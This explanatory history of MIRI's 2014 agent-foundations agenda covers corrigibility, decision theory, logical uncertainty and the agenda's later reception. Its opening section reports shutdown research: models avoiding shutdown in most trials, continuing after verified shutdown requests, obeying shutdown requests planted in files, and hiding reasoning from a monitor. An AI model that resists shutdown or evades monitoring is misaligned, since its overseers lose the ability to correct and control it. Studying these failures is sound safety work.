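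*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result weakens if the machine is overconfident or the person's decisions are poor evidence of what is good. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, adds that the machine must already be trying to serve the person's interests, which is an unsolved problem. The drug example fails for this reason, since that agent never doubts that it should maximise satisfaction.

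The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes an agent with no preference between histories of different lengths. He proved that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents without this preference in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a different button to lengthen the game. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the game's length. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each equally often scores 1, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. The trained agents came close to the maximum neutrality score and collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever length of game they had.

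Thorstad objects that such agents can perform far worse than ordinary ones. A neutral agent chooses the shorter game half the time, however many extra coins the longer game offers. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent that always prolonged the game to get the coins would have the reason to avoid shutdown that Thornley wants to remove. But an assistant that often stopped early without being asked would not be very useful.

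Hudson changes the reward and lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to put effort into blocking updates in advance. For each action, the agent receives the value expected under its old goal if it refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It maximizes only this immediate reward. In the button example, leaving the button alone while accepting updates is worth 10 plus the bonus, and disabling the button is worth at most 9 plus the bonus, so the agent leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown.

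This design meets the paper's conditions except the one about successors, for which Hudson offers an extension. The basic version would still let the button decay, because upkeep gives the agent 9.9 plus the bonus and neglect gives it 10 plus the bonus, so the builders would have to maintain the button themselves. In grid worlds, standard training produced agents that resisted updates, while training with the changed goal produced corrigible ones. Changing only the prompt made language models disguise their reasoning much less often to avoid being caught and shut down by a monitor.

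An earlier proposal, Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), adds a safety layer to utility maximisers to counteract their incentive to resist changes. Hudson objects that the proposal has problems when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent maximises the discounted sum of its future rewards, no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a class of environments in which the agent can shut itself down or rewire its own reward. The theorem does not apply to Hudson's agent because that agent gives future rewards no weight.

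### Do current systems accept shutdown?

Thorstad doubts that shutdown is hard in the cases that matter most, where carrying on would cause a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI system might likewise prefer to continue and still stop on request, either because it cares what people want or because the request warns it of danger. He argues that Thornley's theorem omits this possibility, and that a system's values could be imperfect without being nearly bad enough to make it ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would, by default, resist shutdown when continuing would be catastrophic. It is less reassuring for a designer, who most needs the off switch to work when the system's values are worse than anyone expected.

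Early experiments were hard to interpret. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that confusion caused much of it. A Palisade employee replied on LessWrong that confusion does not explain why some models disobeyed even explicit instructions to put shutdown first.

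In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues reported a much larger test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and let models check whether each request came from the authorised operator. Seven models faced 63,000 such tests. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in sessions with real developers. The worst result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models carried on after confirming that a request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

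These low rates are good news about obedience, the simplest of the conditions from 2014. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether a model would disable the stopping mechanism beforehand or build a helper that ignored it, the failures that utility indifference could not prevent.

They also found that models can obey too readily when they have no way to check a request. Without the check, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to comply with 23% of genuine requests on the harder benchmark, compared with none when it could check. Biyani and colleagues then hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. The models should have ignored these requests and kept working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely disobeyed a genuine request, stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 stopped for one, and Qwen for none.

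## The technical agenda, from draft to release

Corrigibility was one of six topics in MIRI's technical agenda, which took at least five months to write. On 21 July, MIRI told donors in its *2014 summer matching challenge* (2014) that it was writing an overview of the Friendly AI agenda "(as we see it) so far". The overview was in late draft by the October newsletter. On 1 December, MIRI wrote in its *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014) that it expected to publish the overview within the month. It did so on 23 December, after the year's last newsletter, so none of the six issues announced the release.

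By then Soares had also written a guide to MIRI's research which, like the overview, was for newcomers. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser said it took students through the subjects and papers they needed for each part of the agenda.

### Three challenges and four tests

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) sets out three challenges. Developers need to build a system that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and to specify goals that are good for people. The system also has to be corrigible, because its first version will contain mistakes.

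Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing alone could show that a system was reliable. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this trick, and a superintelligent system might find far stranger ones.

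They therefore wanted, before anyone built such a system, a precise account of the problem it is meant to solve. Their example was computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their programs had to approximate.

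They chose topics that met four criteria. A topic had to be tractable, with concrete problems that people could start on at once. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification (mathematically proving that software meets its specification), although they considered that crucial. It had to focus on aligning systems rather than making them more capable. Finally, it had to be work that developers could not safely delegate to machines. Developers could leave computer vision to a capable system because it would have its own reasons to see better. But if a system had reasons to deceive its developers, they could not trust it to find out how to remove those reasons.

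Focus is the test the topics pass least clearly, since a better theory of reasoning would also help people build more capable systems. Soares and Fallenstein admitted this, but replied that while developers might well reach superintelligence with methods they did not understand, they were unlikely to align it that way.

Each topic has a supporting paper. "Corrigibility" was the first, and MIRI released the second, on decision theory, on 16 December with its *New report*. The other four are dated 2015 on MIRI's web page for the whole set, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The first four topics in the table concern reliability.

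| Topic | Question | Supporting paper | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it? | "Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models" | 2015 |
| Decision theory | Which available action is best? | "Toward Idealized Decision Theory" | 16 December 2014 |
| Logical uncertainty | How probable is a mathematical statement one has not yet checked? | "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty" | 2015 |
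| Vingean reflection | When should an agent trust a smarter one? | "Vingean Reflection" | 2015 |
| Error tolerance | How can people correct a system that could resist? | "Corrigibility" | 18 October 2014 |
| Value learning | How can a system learn what people want? | "The Value Learning Problem" | 2015 |

### Where existing theory fails

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of learning treats the learner as separate from the world. The learner sees one bit at a time and predicts the next. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the bits, and it gives shorter programs more weight. Adding ten bits to a program's length cuts its starting weight to about a thousandth. A real agent, however, runs on hardware inside the world it is studying, so it should consider only worlds that could contain it. Nobody knew how to define that set of worlds.

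Marcus Hutter extended the theory to a learner that also acts and receives rewards through its observations. Soares and Fallenstein expected a very capable agent of this kind to seize control of the channel that delivers the reward. Its designers would do better to give it goals about the world itself, but the agent must still be able to apply those goals when its model of the world changes. If they want diamond and define it as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, an agent that later adopts a quantum model of physics needs some way to find the carbon atoms in that model.

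Ordinary probability theory does not cover logical uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. One example is a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball through one of two chutes. A person who does not know which machine is inside can assign a probability to each chute. But the theory requires a person who has the complete plans to be certain where the ball will come out, even with no time to trace its path. The theory also requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. No limited reasoner can obey this rule for implications it has not discovered.

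Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict what a smarter mind will do. An agent that could work out its successor's every action would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent with a smarter successor has to trust it on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does, and that the agent reasons soundly.

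Löb's theorem rules out the simplest version of this argument. Suppose both agents act only on what they can prove from the same axioms, and the first wants to assume that whatever those axioms prove is true. The theorem says that if the axioms prove "if we can prove X, then X is true", they also prove X. An agent that made the assumption for every X could therefore prove anything, including that a disastrous plan is safe. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last. MIRI's researchers had found partial solutions in logic and were trying to extend them to probabilistic reasoning.

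A reliable agent also needs good goals. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people could not write these out in full, just as they could not write out a rule for recognising cats in pictures, so the system would have to learn them from examples. If its programmers label scenes of happy people "good" and scenes of suffering "bad", the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and the system might then build smiling dolls. To avoid this, it would have to notice questions that its examples don't settle, such as whether the figures must be alive, and ask about them.

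For error tolerance, they also considered a system that tries to have little effect on the world. "Little effect" is hard to define because the computer's own memory is a physical object, and because the system influences its programmers, who affect the world in unpredictable ways.

### An example from decision theory

Soares explained the problem to a wider audience with a game in his blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. Two players in separate rooms each hold a token worth $100 to them and $200 to the other player. Without communicating, each decides whether to keep the token or give it to the other. If both give, each gets $200, and if both keep, each gets $100. If only one gives, the player who keeps gets $300 and the other gets nothing.

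Let *p* be the chance that the other player gives. Giving is worth 200*p* dollars, and keeping is worth 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*), which is 200*p* + 100. So keeping is worth $100 more, whatever *p* is. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, in which an action's value depends only on what it causes.

Now suppose the players are two copies of one program. They will do the same thing, so each will get either $200 or $100. A program that follows causal decision theory still keeps its token, because its choice has no causal effect on the other copy, and it gets $100.

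The copies do not have to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice 90% of the time, giving is worth $180 on average and keeping is worth $120. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) points out that an AI system could face a Newcomblike problem of this kind with its own programmers, who know how it works.

Under evidential decision theory, a rival of the causal theory, an agent judges each action by how good the outcome would be given the news that it had taken that action. The theory recommends giving the token away, but it fails in other cases. Suppose an agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. He asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An evidential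 agent that receives the request pays, because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal. It receives the request 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that always refuses.

A causal agent refuses this request but gives in to a different threat. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a causal agent pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not threaten an agent he knew would refuse.

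Soares and Fallenstein show that a causal agent would only partly repair this fault in itself. If the researcher was going to read its code later, the agent would make itself refuse, because the change would affect what he read. If he already had its original code, the agent would leave the fault in place, because no change could cause him to predict anything different. Under some assumptions, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the repair. This is a good argument against leaving decision theory to the machines, because a system with a flawed standard for decisions uses the same standard to judge improvements.

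They thought updateless decision theory (UDT) was more promising. Because a UDT agent sticks to its overall plan, it refuses to pay even after seeing the virus. It also treats its choice as the output of a program, so when it considers giving away its token, it supposes that every copy of the program gives one away too.

Nobody knew how to define that supposition in general. One version of UDT searches for proofs that a given choice leads to a given outcome, starting with the best outcome. This can fail because anything follows from a false assumption. For example, a program might always pick "low", worth 1, when it could have picked "medium", worth 2, or "high", worth 3. Since it provably never picks "medium", one can prove that picking "medium" would yield 3, and the method may recommend "medium".

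Benson-Tilsen's "UDT with known search order", released on 30 October, deals with agents that reason about themselves in this way. Such an agent can "play chicken with the universe" by taking any action that it proves it will not take. If its axioms are consistent, it will then never find such a proof, so it cannot be misled by one. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), this is the only way to guarantee the best behaviour for a class of simple agents. The result applies only to agents in a predictable universe that know the order in which they search for proofs, so it leaves most of the problem open.

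Many philosophers reject the argument's first step and hold that keeping the token is rational even against a copy. Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee's report on an article about a later theory by Yudkowsky and Soares in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thought the theory was wrong, and the journal rejected the article. Part of the dispute is over whether to ask which action is best or which kind of agent to build. Once the virus is out, refusing costs the agent an extra $50 million, so it is hard to call refusal the best action. But even causal decision theory recommends that a designer build an agent that refuses. MIRI's case is therefore stronger as advice to designers than as an account of rational choice.

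### The revision

MIRI later revised the agenda for an anthology and renamed it "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests". MIRI explained in a July 2016 note added to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* that the new title would distinguish the agenda from a second one. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), the second agenda, covers eight areas of research on learning systems.

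*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) keeps the same six topics but moves the four tests to the introduction and makes several claims more cautious. The original states that AI will clearly equal or exceed human intelligence one day, barring catastrophe, while the revision makes this depend on continued progress. The revision also says that theory would make alignment "markedly" rather than "drastically" easier, and adds that it is unclear whether anyone can fully solve the problems.

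### Objections and an outside review

When MIRI invited comments on LessWrong, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. He thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Soares agreed that a prototype would help, but nobody had one, and he thought it unwise to wait for one. He cited Shannon's work on chess as real progress made without a machine that could play well. Another reader answered that engineers had needed experiments as well as theory to build aeroplanes and long bridges. Soares accepted this, but did not think existing systems were close enough to general intelligence for practical work on them to be relevant later.

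The first reader turned out mostly right about method. Companies built very capable systems by training large neural networks, without solving the agenda's problems, and researchers now learn a great deal about safety by experimenting on those systems. Soares had expected general intelligence to require more than deeper neural networks. But he and Fallenstein had also warned that developers might succeed without understanding their own methods, which is roughly what happened. Their claim that such systems would be very hard to align has not been settled.

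Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016. It examined five results from 2015 and 2016, four on logical uncertainty and one on reflection, with help from its technical advisers and eight outside academics. One staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

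Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", and decided against giving $1.5 million a year. It was unsure of its judgment because few people were qualified to assess the work, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on alignment. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. This prediction is a reason to discount the verdict on quality a little, but it does not affect the advisers' point about deep learning. The case they described now looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

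### What followed

One of the five results, on "logical induction", was unpublished until MIRI released it as a paper in September 2016. The paper treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a bet on a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner must set its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if about one in ten distant digits of pi is a 7 and the reasoner kept pricing bets on 7 at 30 cents, a trader could profit indefinitely by selling those bets, so the price has to approach 10 cents. The paper gives an algorithm that meets this standard but is far too slow to use. The result was the agenda's clearest success and substantially answered one of its original questions.

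A respected machine learning researcher reviewed this work very favourably. Largely for that reason, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years in 2017. It was still sceptical of the research, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field and worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

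MIRI began another line of research in 2017, kept most of it secret, and announced at the end of 2020 that the research had largely failed. In January 2024, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its remaining agent foundations researchers left that year to work independently. As of 2026, MIRI argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.
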